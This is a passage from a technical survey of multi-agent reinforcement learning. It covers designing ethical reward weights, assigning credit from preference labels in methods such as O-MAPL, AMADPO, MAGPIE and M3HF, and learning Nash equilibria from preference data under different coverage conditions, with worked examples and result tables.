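A weight just above 1.5 makes always stopping better than never stopping, but the robot would still stop only in narrow corridors. The weight must exceed 2 to make always stopping the best of the three policies. A sufficient weight always exists if the environment is finite and at least one policy fully satisfies the ethical objective. But the designer must already have the ethical scores, so the method doesn't determine what counts as a violation or how serious it is.

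*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2023) extends the guarantee to several agents that have their own tasks but share an ethical objective. The target is an *ethical equilibrium*, a joint policy in which every agent puts the ethical objective before its own task. The guarantee covers situations where only some of the agents need to act, such as when many people walk past a pond in which someone is drowning.

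The test is a game in which agents gather apples to survive, and some are better at it than others. Agents can put apples into a donation box or take them out. With the designed reward, each agent learned separately when to donate and when to take, and the group made up for the differences in ability well enough for all to survive.

The original method assumes that agents see the whole state and learn optimal policies, which limits it to small problems. *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) drops these assumptions and handles a version of the apple game with more than 10⁶⁴ states. The algorithm first trains agents to improve their task performance only where this doesn't reduce their ethical performance. It then searches for a weight that makes the resulting joint policy optimal under a single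 combined reward. The experiments showed that too large a weight can stop agents from learning their own tasks at all.

In these experiments the agents learned to keep everyone alive, but the formal definition requires only that at least one Nash equilibrium of the redesigned game be ethical. The game may also have unethical equilibria, and agents trained by someone else could settle on one of them, just as players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma can get stuck in mutual defection.

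When there are several moral values, the designer also has to rank them. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, guarantee that a single agent learns to follow a given ranking. Their example is an autonomous car whose values are safety, comfort and achievement (reaching its destination). The car learns different behaviour when the ranking changes.

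An organisation may find it easier to choose between results than to state an order or a set of weights. *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir, 2025) therefore computes every *Pareto-optimal* protocol for a fire department, meaning those that no alternative beats on all values. If three protocols score (5, 0), (7, 2) and (6, 3) on two values, the method discards (5, 0), because (7, 2) is better on both. The department then chooses between the other two. This avoids the problem with units, because changing a value's units doesn't change which protocol scores higher on it.

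### Where the assumptions may fail

Learning shared groundings requires people to agree on what each value means. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume this agreement in fields such as medicine, but not in every multicultural society. Even within one workplace, some people may take fairness to mean an equal workload and others a balance of give and take. If the model learns only the first meaning, it could give fairness too little weight for people who hold the second. Measuring coherence could reveal the disagreement, but only if people label the groundings themselves. Meanings can also shift over time, as norms do, and a fixed dataset would not reflect the change.

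Weighted sums also exclude some reasonable preferences. Suppose a hospital can run its robots carefully, fast or at a moderate pace, with these scores for one day:

| | Safety | Speed | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Fast | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Moderate | 4 | 4 | 4 |

No set of weights makes the moderate pace the best choice, because one of the other policies always has a total of at least 5. The staff could still prefer the moderate pace because neither value drops to zero. Alternating between careful and fast days would average 5 on each value, which looks better than 4 on each, but one value would score zero each day.

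A non-linear rule, such as judging each policy by its lower score, could favour the moderate pace. The designer would then have to decide whether to apply the rule to averages or to each day. Alternating scores 5 under the first option and 0 under the second. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) points out that these two criteria can differ only when the rule is non-linear, and that reports of average reward and average violations can't distinguish them. For example, a robot that commits one violation on every run has the same average as one that commits ten violations on every tenth run.

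With several agents, the shape of each agent's utility function can also affect whether they cooperate. In *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities*, simulated agents decided how much to contribute to a common pool, and they cooperated much less when their utility functions made them risk-averse.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest neural networks as a more flexible alternative to weighted sums, but note that these would be much harder to interpret. They would prefer weights that depend on the context, so that a driver could favour efficiency on the open road and sustainability in crowded neighbourhoods.

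Inferring weights from behaviour assumes that people choose according to their values, with other motives only breaking ties. But someone who takes the cheapest train may have little money. In the Swiss data, travellers in the cost cluster had an average income about 9% below that of the whole sample, so the cluster's weights may partly reflect their budgets. People may also choose out of habit, or to influence a system they know is learning from them.

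The most serious objection to using weights is that some harms should not be offset by any benefit. With weights of 0.9 on safety and 0.1 on comfort, nine points of comfort make up for the loss of one point of safety. A larger weight on safety raises the amount of comfort required, but enough comfort can still make up for any injury. The alternative is to rank safety strictly above comfort, so that comfort only decides between equally safe options. This prevents comfort from offsetting injuries, but it would also make passengers put up with any amount of discomfort for a tiny gain in safety.

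Designers can instead set limits. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, found that many researchers treat ethics as an extra reward, while others treat it as a constraint on what the agent may do. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests choosing only among policies that reach a minimum level on each moral value. Such limits prevent a high score on one value from making up for a very low score on another, but somebody has to set them, and there may be no policy that satisfies them all.

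Ethical reward design comes close to ranking ethics strictly above the agent's task, because the designer raises the ethical weight wₑ until no available gain on the task is worth a violation. Trade-offs can still occur within the ethical score. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues add the penalties for violations to the rewards for good deeds, so if the two conflict, an agent could break a rule to earn a larger reward for helping.

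Some values may have neither a fixed rate at which one trades off against another nor a fixed order of priority. AIhub's *Designing value aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) describes vehicles for which safety might always come before comfort, while the priority between punctuality and saving energy depends on the trip. In some contexts neither clearly takes priority, and the vehicle can then leave the decision to the passenger or a fleet management system. An algorithm that fits weights to the passenger's choices would return a precise number even if the passenger had no settled view.

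## Judging a team and assigning credit to its members

People who agree on how to weigh their values may still find a team of agents hard to judge, because the team's result does not show which members did well. Ordinary RLHF is enough if the team has one goal and one computer controls all its members. The computer can then treat the team as a single agent whose actions are combinations of the members' actions, and RLHF trains this controller on people's comparisons of whole-team runs.

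### When a team can count as one agent

The objection is right about some teams. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) simulates a phone factory with three stages: mounting components, assembly and testing. One agent runs each stage at low, medium or high speed. The agents share a goal, and all can see how much work is waiting at every stage. A single controller could therefore run the line by choosing among 27 combinations of speeds. This would not work if the agents had conflicting interests, as in the games that Zhang and colleagues study, because there would be no single total to maximise.

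The number of possible action combinations also grows exponentially with the size of the team. Ten agents with three actions each have 59,049 combinations, and twenty have about 3.5 billion. The Multi-Agent Transformer (Wen, Kuba et al., 2022) avoids this problem by choosing one agent's action after another, much as a language model writes one word at a time. For twenty agents, it makes twenty choices among three actions instead of one choice among 3.5 billion. But it still needs every agent's observations.

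Deployed agents often can't share everything they observe. Suppose the two hospital robots at opposite ends of the narrow corridor each have an urgent load half the time, and neither knows what the other is carrying. If exactly one robot enters, the team scores 2 if that robot's load is urgent and 1 if it is routine. If both enter or both wait, the team scores 0.

| Who decides | Best rule | Average score |
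|---|---|---|
| One controller that knows both loads | Send an urgent load if there is one | 1.75 |
| Two robots that each know their own load | Robot A always enters and robot B always waits | 1.5 |

The robots can't follow the controller's rule, because it depends on both loads. If each robot entered only when its own load was urgent, half the time they would either both enter or both wait, and the average would fall to 1. More preference labels would not remove the gap between 1.75 and 1.5, since both figures are calculated with the correct reward. A radio link would remove it, and the team would again be equivalent to one agent.

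Researchers call this setting a decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. All agents receive the same reward, but each acts on its own observations. The usual approach is centralised training with decentralised execution, in which the training algorithm has access to everything that happened to every agent, but each agent learns a policy that needs only its own observations. In the corridor, such an algorithm could teach the robots the convention that A goes first.

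### What a team label leaves open

Suppose one joint trajectory of two robots earns a total of 3 points and another earns 1. The Bradley-Terry formula gives an 88% chance that a rater prefers the first. Robot A could have earned all 3 of the first trajectory's points, 1 of them, or none, with robot B earning the rest. The prediction is 88% in each case because the formula uses only the totals. A team label therefore can't show which robot did well, no matter how many times raters compare the same two trajectories.

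Credit assignment means working out how much each agent contributed. If the true split is (0, 3) and the reward model learns (3, 0), training each robot on its own share would reinforce A's useless behaviour and teach B nothing. Giving both robots the full 3 points avoids choosing a split, but it rewards A for whatever it did while B succeeded. Such errors tend to average out if A works with many different partners, though a larger team needs more runs. The same ambiguity arises when developers train several language models together on the quality of a joint answer.

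A better comparison changes one robot at a time, for example by combining A's behaviour from the first trajectory with B's from the second. If the robots' contributions are additive, a total of 3 means that A accounts for the whole difference between the original trajectories, and a total of 1 means that B does. But if the robots have to lift a bed together, their contributions aren't additive. The total could fall to 1 whichever of them stops helping. Each robot is then necessary for the full 2 points, and there is no uniquely correct way to divide the credit.

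### Inferring credit from labels on the whole team

In early work, the structure of the reward model determined how credit was divided. The *Preference Transformer* (2023), designed for single agents, scores each time step based on the steps before it and adds up the scores with learned weights, so some steps can count more than others. Zhu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Global Preferences*, extended the idea to teams with MAPT, a model that captures dependencies between agents as well as over time. They found that it substantially improved performance on cooperative tasks and that its learned reward closely resembled rewards designed by experts.

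In *Offline Multi-Agent Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Agent-aware Direct Preference Optimization*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2025) later compared MAPT's rewards with the true rewards on a difficult task in the video game StarCraft and found that MAPT failed to recover them. Weights can explain the team labels without describing what each agent contributed.

*O-MAPL* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) also uses only team labels, but learns policies without a separate reward model. In reinforcement learning, Q is the value of taking a certain joint action now and acting well afterwards, and V is the value of being in a certain state. The reward for a step equals Q minus the discounted V of the next state. For example, if a joint action is worth 10 and the discounted value of the next state is 8, the reward is 2. Every Q therefore implies exactly one reward, so an algorithm can fit Q to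 the preference labels directly.

O-MAPL works from a fixed dataset of compared trajectories:

1. Give each agent its own small functions q and v, which depend only on what that agent observes and, for q, what it does. A mixing network adds up the q's to get Q and the v's to get V, using non-negative weights that can vary with the situation.
2. Adjust the q's and the weights so that the rewards they imply make the labels as probable as possible.
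3. Adjust the v's so that V stays consistent with Q. Roughly, V should equal the value of the better actions available in that state.
4. Train each agent to imitate the actions in the dataset, giving every action a weight of exp((Q − V)/β). Here β controls how strongly the agent favours actions from joint actions that beat expectations.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

In step 4, all agents receive the same weight at a given moment, including any agent that made a mistake. Credit comes from averaging. Suppose A and B each have a good action worth 1 and a poor action worth 0, the dataset contains all four combinations equally often, and β is 1. Since V is the same in every row, we can leave it out:

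| A's action | B's action | Q | Weight, exp(Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | 2 | 7.39 |
| good | poor | 1 | 2.72 |
| poor | good | 1 | 2.72 |
| poor | poor | 0 | 1.00 |

A's good action has a total weight of 10.11 and its poor action has 3.72, so A learns to choose the good one 73% of the time. B's influence cancels out because B acted well equally often alongside each of A's actions. If the dataset contained only the two middle rows, A's actions would have equal weight and A would choose between them at random. Bui and colleagues prove that training the agents separately in this way gives the best solution to the team's imitation problem among policies in which agents act independently. The proof takes the learned Q and V as given, so it doesn't guarantee that they are correct.

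They tested O-MAPL on StarCraft battles and on simulated robot bodies whose joints belong to different agents. The StarCraft datasets had 2,000 pairs of trajectories per task. Labels came either from a rule that prefers trajectories from better-quality datasets or from the language model GPT-4o, which received details such as units' health and positions. These are the win rates for one battle of ten units against ten:

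| Method | Rule-based labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the preferred trajectories | 38.7% | 46.3% |
| A single-agent preference method for each agent separately | 28.5% | 41.0% |
| Learning a reward first, then a policy | 40.6% | 52.5% |
| Adding up the agents' values with equal weights | 47.9% | 57.0% |
| O-MAPL | 53.7% | 61.1% |

Applying a single-agent method to each agent did worse than plain imitation. Most of the improvement over that method came from adding up the agents' values, and learning how to weight them contributed a few more points. On two of the 19 StarCraft tasks, equal weights did slightly better than O-MAPL with rule-based labels. The standard deviations in this battle were 22 to 27 points, so small differences mean little. Bui and colleagues did not compare O-MAPL with a single controller for the whole team, so the results don't measure how much performance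 would be lost by treating the team as one agent.

### Asking about each agent

The alternative is to collect labels on individual agents. Kou and colleagues focus on recordings in which good agents belong to losing teams. This could easily happen if, for example, human operators of differing skill controlled the robots. Imitating the better team's run would then teach some agents the worse of two behaviours.

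Their method, AMADPO, adds to each team label one label per agent, recording whether that agent did better in the first run or the second. An earlier method asked GPT-4o to rank the agents against one another at every time step. For one pair of ten-step runs with five agents, that would take 200 comparisons, while AMADPO would need five. Mu and colleagues add that comparing agents with one another makes little sense when they have different roles, such as one that announces a destination and one that travels there.

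AMADPO first trains a predictor on both kinds of labels. The predictor gives each agent a score in each run, and a formula turns the scores into weights that add up to one. If two agents score 2 and 0, their weights in the preferred run are 0.88 and 0.12, so training moves the policies mainly towards what the better agent did. In the other run, training moves the policies away from the recorded behaviour, so AMADPO reverses the weights. The worse agent then gets 0.88, and the policies mostly keep the good behaviour. Without the reversal, the average return on one StarCraft dataset fell from 9.46 to 6.82.

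Kou and colleagues tested AMADPO on 12 StarCraft maps, with two datasets per map that mixed agents of different quality. A script supplied every label, judging teams by the game's true reward and individual agents by the quality of the policy that controlled them. AMADPO used 500 labelled pairs and 3,000 unlabelled pairs per dataset. On 19 of the 24 datasets, it had a higher average return than ICQ, a standard method that trained on the true reward, although several of the differences were tiny. On one map with eight marines per side, AMADPO scored 14.97, ICQ scored 11.54, and ICQ with MAPT's learned reward scored 2.7.

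The preferences could beat the reward from which a script derived them because the labels on individual agents also identified which agents had the better policies, information the team reward did not contain. A person watching a battle would have to work that out. Even with these labels, the choice of predictor mattered. Two simpler networks often gave poor agents more than an equal share of the weight, while the two based on transformers, including MAPT, separated good agents from poor ones better.

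### A separate teacher for every agent

Mu and colleagues drop team labels altogether. In their method, MAGPIE, each agent has a teacher who judges only how well that agent contributed to the team's goal. This resembles the set-up of Zhang and colleagues, in which each agent also has its own labels, except that MAGPIE's teachers all want the same outcome. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. The agents act in the environment, and the algorithm stores what happened.
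2. At regular intervals, the algorithm draws 300 pairs of short segments for each agent. The agent's teacher picks the better segment in each pair.
3. The algorithm fits a separate reward model to each teacher's labels using the Bradley-Terry formula. It adds a penalty if a segment that the teacher preferred has a lower estimated return for the whole team.
4. It adds up the agents' reward models to get a team reward, then uses this to rescore all the stored experience.
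5. A standard algorithm called QMIX trains the agents on the team reward. QMIX learns a value function for each agent and combines them so that the team's value never falls when one agent's value rises.
6. The agents act again with their new policies, and the process repeats.

For three agents, each round of feedback needs 900 judgements, or about an hour of work at four seconds each.

Mu and colleagues prove that improving one agent at a time leads to a Nash equilibrium if teachers prefer a change in their agent's behaviour exactly when it raises the team's return. This is a strong assumption, because each teacher would have to understand the effects on the whole team. Giving each agent its own teacher is supposed to make that unnecessary. The equilibrium may also be poor. For example, two robots might have to carry a bed by the same route, where the new route is worth 10, the old route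 5 and splitting up 0. Both taking the old route is a Nash equilibrium, because neither robot gains by switching alone. MAGPIE's practical version searches for the highest total and could find the new route, but the proof guarantees only an equilibrium.

With imperfect reward models, the guarantee weakens to an approximate equilibrium. An agent may then be able to gain up to

2nε / (1 − γ)

by changing its policy, where n is the number of agents, ε is the largest error in any agent's reward model at any step, and γ is the discount factor. With three agents and the paper's discount factor of 0.99, this is 600 times ε. The error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labels, so halving it takes four times as many.

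Adding up the reward models raises the same problem as adding up two people's rewards, because a point from one teacher may not mean the same as a point from another. Teachers who judge more consistently produce larger score gaps, so their agents would count for more in the total even if every agent's contribution mattered equally. The proof avoids this by assuming all the reward models have the same scale.

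The teachers in all the experiments were scripts. In one simulation, three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding, and the script evaluated agents by distances and collisions, which also determine the task's true reward. MAGPIE performed about as well as QMIX trained on the true reward, both there and in the phone factory, and this remained true with up to six agents. The factory scripts also accounted for the rest of the team. For example, the script for the first stage penalised work piling up at the second. These results show that the algorithm can reassemble a team reward from parts that someone has already designed well.

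MAGPIE also outperformed MAPT and a single reward model for the whole team. But Mu and colleagues gave those two methods a random team label whenever the scripts for individual agents disagreed, to imitate the mental overload of judging a whole team. It seems plausible that people find this hard, but they assumed it, so MAGPIE's advantage is not evidence that separate teachers would help people.

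### Comments during training

A person can also say what went wrong. In *M3HF*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train three agents to prepare a salad in a game based on *Overcooked*, where each agent sees only the squares around it. Delivering the correct salad earns 200 points, and a wrong delivery loses 50. After every 5,000 episodes of training, a person watches a video of the agents and writes comments on it, for at most five rounds.

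One example comment is "I think the red chef needs to be responsible for getting the onion". GPT-4o identifies which agent the comment is about and fills in a ready-made reward formula, which in this case penalises the red chef for being far from the onion. The algorithm adds this reward to the chef's existing ones and gradually reduces the weight of older comments. It then increases the new reward's weight if the agents earn more points on the original task, and reduces it otherwise.

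The person thus assigns the credit, and the language model only has to translate. On one kitchen layout with a three-ingredient salad, the full method averaged 102.7 points. The score fell to 68.7 without the weight adjustments, 45.3 without GPT-4o's sorting of comments, and 43.1 when feedback was given only once, at the start. In a separate comparison on the same task, M3HF reached 164.8 points after 400 rounds of training, against 19.2 for the same learning algorithm without feedback. Because 102.7 and 164.8 are so far apart, figures should probably be compared only within each test.

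To test low-quality feedback, the researchers gave the system a false comment that the agents had completed the task and had nothing to improve. The agents performed only slightly worse than those trained without feedback. The comment was uninformative rather than harmful, so the test doesn't show how persistent bad advice would affect performance. But Wang and colleagues prove that unhelpful comments, however many there are, can lower performance by only a limited amount, under assumptions about how reliably training and measurement work. They also replaced the person giving feedback with Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model that can interpret video. Its suggestions were vague, such as "improve coordination", and brought little benefit.

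M3HF uses the game's original reward to protect against bad comments, which limits what people can teach. Suppose someone tells a hospital robot to wait for patients, but the original reward counts only deliveries. Waiting lowers that count, so the algorithm would reduce the comment's weight as if it were bad advice. M3HF helps agents reach a goal that a programmer has already specified, but it doesn't let people replace that goal with their own values.

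### What counts as human feedback

Only M3HF used feedback from people in the experiments described here:

| Method | Source of the feedback | What it judged |
|---|---|---|
| O-MAPL | A rule based on dataset quality, or GPT-4o | The whole team |
| AMADPO | A script with access to the true reward and each agent's quality | The team and each agent |
| MAGPIE | A script for each role | Each agent |
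| M3HF | People's comments, with separate tests of false and machine-written ones | The team or particular agents |

Bui and colleagues state that no datasets of human preferences existed for multiagent reinforcement learning when they wrote. *Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also obtains its labels by comparing the rewards of whole episodes or with the help of a language model. When labels come from a known reward, the preferences train agents on that reward, and calling them human feedback is misleading. Mu and colleagues are open about this and present automated rules as an advantage because they avoid the cost of human annotators.

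Scripts are useful for testing an algorithm because researchers know the right answer and can measure how close the algorithm gets to it. But scripts don't make the mistakes that people would. Someone judging a team might give too much credit to the agent that moves most or finishes the job, and overlook one that keeps a corridor clear. More labels would reinforce such a bias rather than average it out.

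Labels from a language model raise a different problem, because they reflect that model's idea of good teamwork. O-MAPL won more often with GPT-4o's labels than with rule-based labels on 18 of 19 StarCraft tasks, probably because the rule ranked any trajectory from a better dataset higher, even one that went badly, while GPT-4o's labels could depend on what happened. But winning is a clear standard, and a language model is less certain to agree with hospital staff about when a robot should give way.

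All these experiments took place in simulation. In *Multi-Robot Learning from Human Feedback*, a summary of thesis work, Mattson (2026) notes that research on learning from demonstrations, corrections and preferences has mostly considered single agents and does not yet fully extend to teams. Mattson aims to align real robot teams with what their supervisors intend.

Researchers could check people's judgements in simulation before moving to real robots. They could ask people which agent helped most in a run, then repeat the run many times with a weaker policy for that agent. If the team's results barely changed, the people had credited the wrong agent.

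## Learning an equilibrium from preferences

Methods for training a team assume that all its agents have the same goal. Agents that act for different people can have different rewards, and a joint policy that suits one person may be poor for another, so there is no single best policy to train towards. Zhang and colleagues train towards a Nash equilibrium instead. They mainly ask what preference data a learner needs to find one.

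### The Nash gap and three kinds of coverage

Suppose the two robots at opposite ends of the hospital's narrow corridor work for different departments. A robot that enters while the other waits earns 2, and the one that waits earns 1. If both enter or both wait, neither earns anything. A's payoff comes first:

| | B enters | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A enters | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| A waits | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

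The *Nash gap* measures how far a joint policy is from equilibrium by adding up the most that each agent could gain by changing only its own policy. If both robots enter, each could gain 1 by waiting instead, so the gap is 2. If both wait, each could gain 2 by entering, so the gap is 4. If exactly one enters, neither can gain by changing and the gap is 0, so this game has two equilibria in which the robots don't randomise. Changing the units of an agent's reward can change the size of the gap, but not whether it is zero. Finding an equilibrium therefore doesn't require comparing one person's points with another's, whereas maximising a total does.

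The learner works from a fixed dataset and can't try out new behaviour. Each entry contains two joint trajectories and one preference label per agent.

A dataset covers a joint policy if it contains enough information about what happens under that policy. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three levels of coverage. The last column applies them to the equilibrium in which A enters and B waits:

| Coverage | What the data must include | In the corridor |
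|---|---|---|
| Single-policy | The equilibrium | A enters and B waits |
| Unilateral | The equilibrium and every change to it by one agent | The same, plus both entering and both waiting |
| Uniform | Every joint policy | All four outcomes |

The difference in required coverage grows quickly with the number of agents. If ten agents each choose once among three actions and the equilibrium involves no randomisation, single-policy coverage requires data on one combination of actions, unilateral coverage on 21, and uniform coverage on 59,049. In a longer game, one agent's change of action can lead to new states, and the data must also cover what happens there.

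The comparisons must also link the outcomes to one another, because labels reveal only differences in reward. Suppose people compared A going first with B going first, and both entering with both waiting. Every outcome would appear in the data, but the labels would not show whether B prefers waiting to blocking the corridor.

For a single agent, single-policy coverage is enough, because a cautious learner can treat actions missing from the data as bad, avoid them, and still do about as well as the best policy the data cover. This doesn't work for an equilibrium. The learner has to show that no other agent would gain from an action missing from the data, and an action it treats as bad could still benefit the agent that takes it.

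### Why data on the equilibrium are not enough

Zhang and colleagues prove this with two zero-sum games, in which whatever player 1 earns, player 2 loses. Player 1 chooses a1 or a2 and player 2 chooses b1 or b2. Player 1's earnings are as follows:

| Actions | Game 1 | Game 2 | In the dataset? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1, b1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| a1, b2 | 1 | 0 | no |
| a2, b1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| a2, b2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |

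In Game 1, player 1 does better with a1 than a2 whatever player 2 does, and player 2 does better with b1 than b2 whatever player 1 does, so the equilibrium is (a1, b1). By the same reasoning, the equilibrium of Game 2 is (a2, b2). The dataset contains both outcomes, so it covers the equilibrium of either game. But both outcomes have a payoff of 0.5 in both games, so the labels split 50–50 in either case, and collecting more of them would not help identify which game the players are in.

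Suppose the learner plays a1 with probability p and b1 with probability q. In Game 1, player 1's best reply is a1, which earns 1 − q/2. Player 2's best reply is b1, which holds player 1 to p/2. In a zero-sum game, the current payoffs cancel out when we add up the two players' possible gains, so the Nash gap is the difference between these two figures:

Game 1: (1 − q/2) − p/2 = 1 − (p + q)/2

In Game 2, player 1's best reply is a2, which earns (1 + q)/2, and player 2's is b2, which holds player 1 to (1 − p)/2:

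Game 2: (1 + q)/2 − (1 − p)/2 = (p + q)/2

The two gaps always add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. The learner can't do better by randomising, because the best compromise, p + q = 1, gives a gap of 0.5 in both games.

Observing the rewards directly wouldn't help either, since they are also identical. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, had already shown that single-policy coverage is insufficient with ordinary rewards. Zhang and colleagues extend the result to preferences by noting that anyone who has the rewards can generate Bradley-Terry labels from them, so if labels with single-policy coverage were enough to find an equilibrium, rewards would be too.

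Cui and Du also show that a single missing deviation can make learning fail. In their example, player 1 earns 0.25 at (a1, b1), 0.5 at (a1, b2) and 0.75 at (a2, b2). The dataset covers these three action pairs but not (a2, b1). The equilibrium is (a1, b1) if player 1 earns 0 at the missing pair, and (a2, b2) if player 1 earns 1 there. Whatever the learner does, the Nash gap is at least 0.25 in one of the two cases. They conclude that no condition weaker than unilateral coverage guarantees that a learner can find an equilibrium. Conditions that are neither weaker nor stronger than unilateral coverage might still guarantee it.

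### Why unilateral coverage is enough

Zhang and colleagues prove that unilateral coverage is sufficient by giving an algorithm that works with it:

1. For each agent, find the range of rewards that fits that agent's labels.
2. For every joint policy, calculate the most each agent might earn by deviating, using the highest plausible rewards, and the least it might be earning now, using the lowest.
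3. Add up the differences. With high probability, this total is at least as large as the true Nash gap.
4. Choose the joint policy with the smallest total.

Suppose the players are in Game 1 and the dataset now also covers (a1, b2) and (a2, b1), leaving out only (a2, b2). With enough labels, the learner can work out that player 1 gets 0.5 more from (a1, b2) than from (a1, b1), and 0.5 less from (a2, b1). If payoffs must lie between 0 and 1, then player 1 must get 1 from (a1, b2), 0.5 from (a1, b1) and 0 from (a2, b1). The missing outcome could pay anything from 0 to 1.

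| Joint policy | Most player 1 might gain | Most player 2 might gain | Limit on the Nash gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1, b1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a1, b2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a2, b1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| a2, b2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The algorithm correctly chooses (a1, b1), even though it has no information about (a2, b2). Moving from (a1, b1) to (a2, b2) would require both players to change their actions at once, and a Nash equilibrium requires only that neither player can gain by changing their action alone.

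The general proof follows the same logic. The chosen policy's true gap is no larger than its estimated upper limit. That limit is no larger than the equilibrium's, because the algorithm picks the policy with the smallest limit. The equilibrium's true gap is zero, so its limit comes entirely from uncertainty about the equilibrium and about deviations by one agent. Unilateral coverage keeps that uncertainty small.

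A practical objection to unilateral coverage is that nobody can check for it without already knowing the equilibrium. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, call this circular. They instead require the dataset to cover a known reference policy and every single-agent change to it, which developers can check before training. They also penalise each agent for moving away from the reference, as RLHF does with its starting model.

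Under it, the Nash gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n samples, whereas earlier methods achieved 1/√n, so four times as much data cuts the gap to a quarter instead of a half. But the result is an equilibrium of a different game, in which agents are penalized for departing from the reference. The bound on the gap contains a factor of exp(ηm), where m is the number of agents and η grows as the penalty weakens. With ten agents and η at 1, this factor is about 22,000. The proof covers only one-step games in which the learner observes rewards rather than preferences.

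*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) loosens the unilateral coverage requirement in a different way for two-player preference learning. Under unilateral coverage, the error depends on the deviation that the data cover worst. The paper's guarantee can instead use a better-covered deviation, but it then adds an error for how much worse that deviation is than the opponent's best reply.

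### A practical algorithm and its tests

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical algorithm is computationally inefficient because it has to search all joint policies. In their experiments, they use a simpler method that fits a reward model to each agent's labels and trains a separate model to imitate the behaviour in the dataset. A standard algorithm for teams, with two additions, then trains the agents to maximise the sum of their learned rewards.

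The first addition smooths the rewards over time. Labels apply to whole trajectories, which last 400 steps in the cooking game *Overcooked*. Ten points on the last step and one point on each of ten steps give the same total, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts the same labels. But agents learn more easily from frequent rewards than from one large reward at the end. Zhang and colleagues therefore penalise the reward model for sudden changes in reward between neighbouring steps.

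The other addition is a penalty for actions that are rare in the data. At every step, the agents' reward changes by β times the logarithm of the probability that the imitation model gives to their actions. With β at 1, an action that the recorded agents took half the time lowers the reward by 0.7 points, and one they took once in a thousand times lowers it by 6.9. The penalty can't exceed 10 points per step.

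The experiments compared four datasets of equal size. Expert agents had trained fully, half-trained agents had stopped early, and random agents chose every action by chance. In the unilateral data, one half-trained agent played with experts. The results in *Overcooked*, where two agents cook and serve dishes, were:

| Dataset | Composition | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse | Equal parts expert, unilateral, half-trained and random | 238.9 ± 3.5 |
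| With unilateral data | Half expert, a quarter unilateral, a quarter random | 221.8 ± 26.7 |
| Without unilateral data | Three quarters expert, a quarter random | 35.3 ± 55.2 |
| Expert only | All expert | 3.4 ± 7.2 |

Replacing some of the expert play with unilateral data raised the score from 35.3 to 221.8 with one learning algorithm and from 50.3 to 215.0 with another. A third scored zero with both datasets.

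Expert data alone probably failed because experts play about equally well every time, so comparing two good runs shows little about what makes a run good. Similarly, a learner could not tell Game 1 from Game 2 using labels on two outcomes worth 0.5 each. Zhang and colleagues don't report how well agents would have done by imitating the experts, the obvious alternative when a dataset contains only expert play.

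Results on the three other tasks were less clear. In Spread, where agents try to cover a set of landmarks without colliding, all four datasets gave almost the same score. In Reference, each agent has to tell the other which landmark to go to. Expert-only data did much worse than the other three datasets, but adding random play fixed this, with or without unilateral data. Tag, in which three agents chase a faster one, was the exception to the general pattern. It requires precise movement, and the proportion of expert play mattered more than the diversity of the data. The evidence that unilateral data in particular helps therefore comes mainly from *Overcooked*.

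The two additions also differed in how much they helped. Agents trained on the diverse *Overcooked* dataset scored zero without the penalty for leaving the data and 240 with the largest penalty tested. Smoothing improved results in Spread and Reference, but agents did slightly better without it in *Overcooked* and Tag. In *Overcooked*, the learned rewards for individual steps had almost no correlation with the true ones. Zhang and colleagues explain that a model that rewards cooking a dish instead of serving it gives nearly the same total reward, because every completed dish involves both.

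The method also didn't scale well to more agents. In Spread with four agents, those trained with unilateral data did much better than random ones, scoring −31.1 per agent against −50.8. With seven agents, they did worse than random ones, scoring −25.5 against −23.6.

### Whether the tests involve conflicting interests

The theory covers agents with different rewards, but in all these tests the learning agents cooperate. Tag normally has two opposing sides, and Zhang and colleagues made it cooperative by giving the fleeing agent a fixed policy. They measured total returns, not Nash gaps.

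The practical algorithm is also unsuitable for agents with conflicting interests, because it maximises the sum of their rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, it would push the agents towards mutual cooperation, which has the highest total but is not an equilibrium. In the zero-sum games, the two players' rewards always add up to the same number, so the algorithm would have nothing to maximise except closeness to the data. The tests show that varied data can help a team learn from preferences, but not that the method finds an equilibrium between opponents.

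A program, rather than people, generated the labels from the true returns, with so little noise that a trajectory one standard deviation better than another won 99% of comparisons. It labelled about 384,000 pairs for each particle-world task (Spread, Reference and Tag). At four seconds per judgement, one person would need more than 400 hours to label one task's pairs for a single agent.

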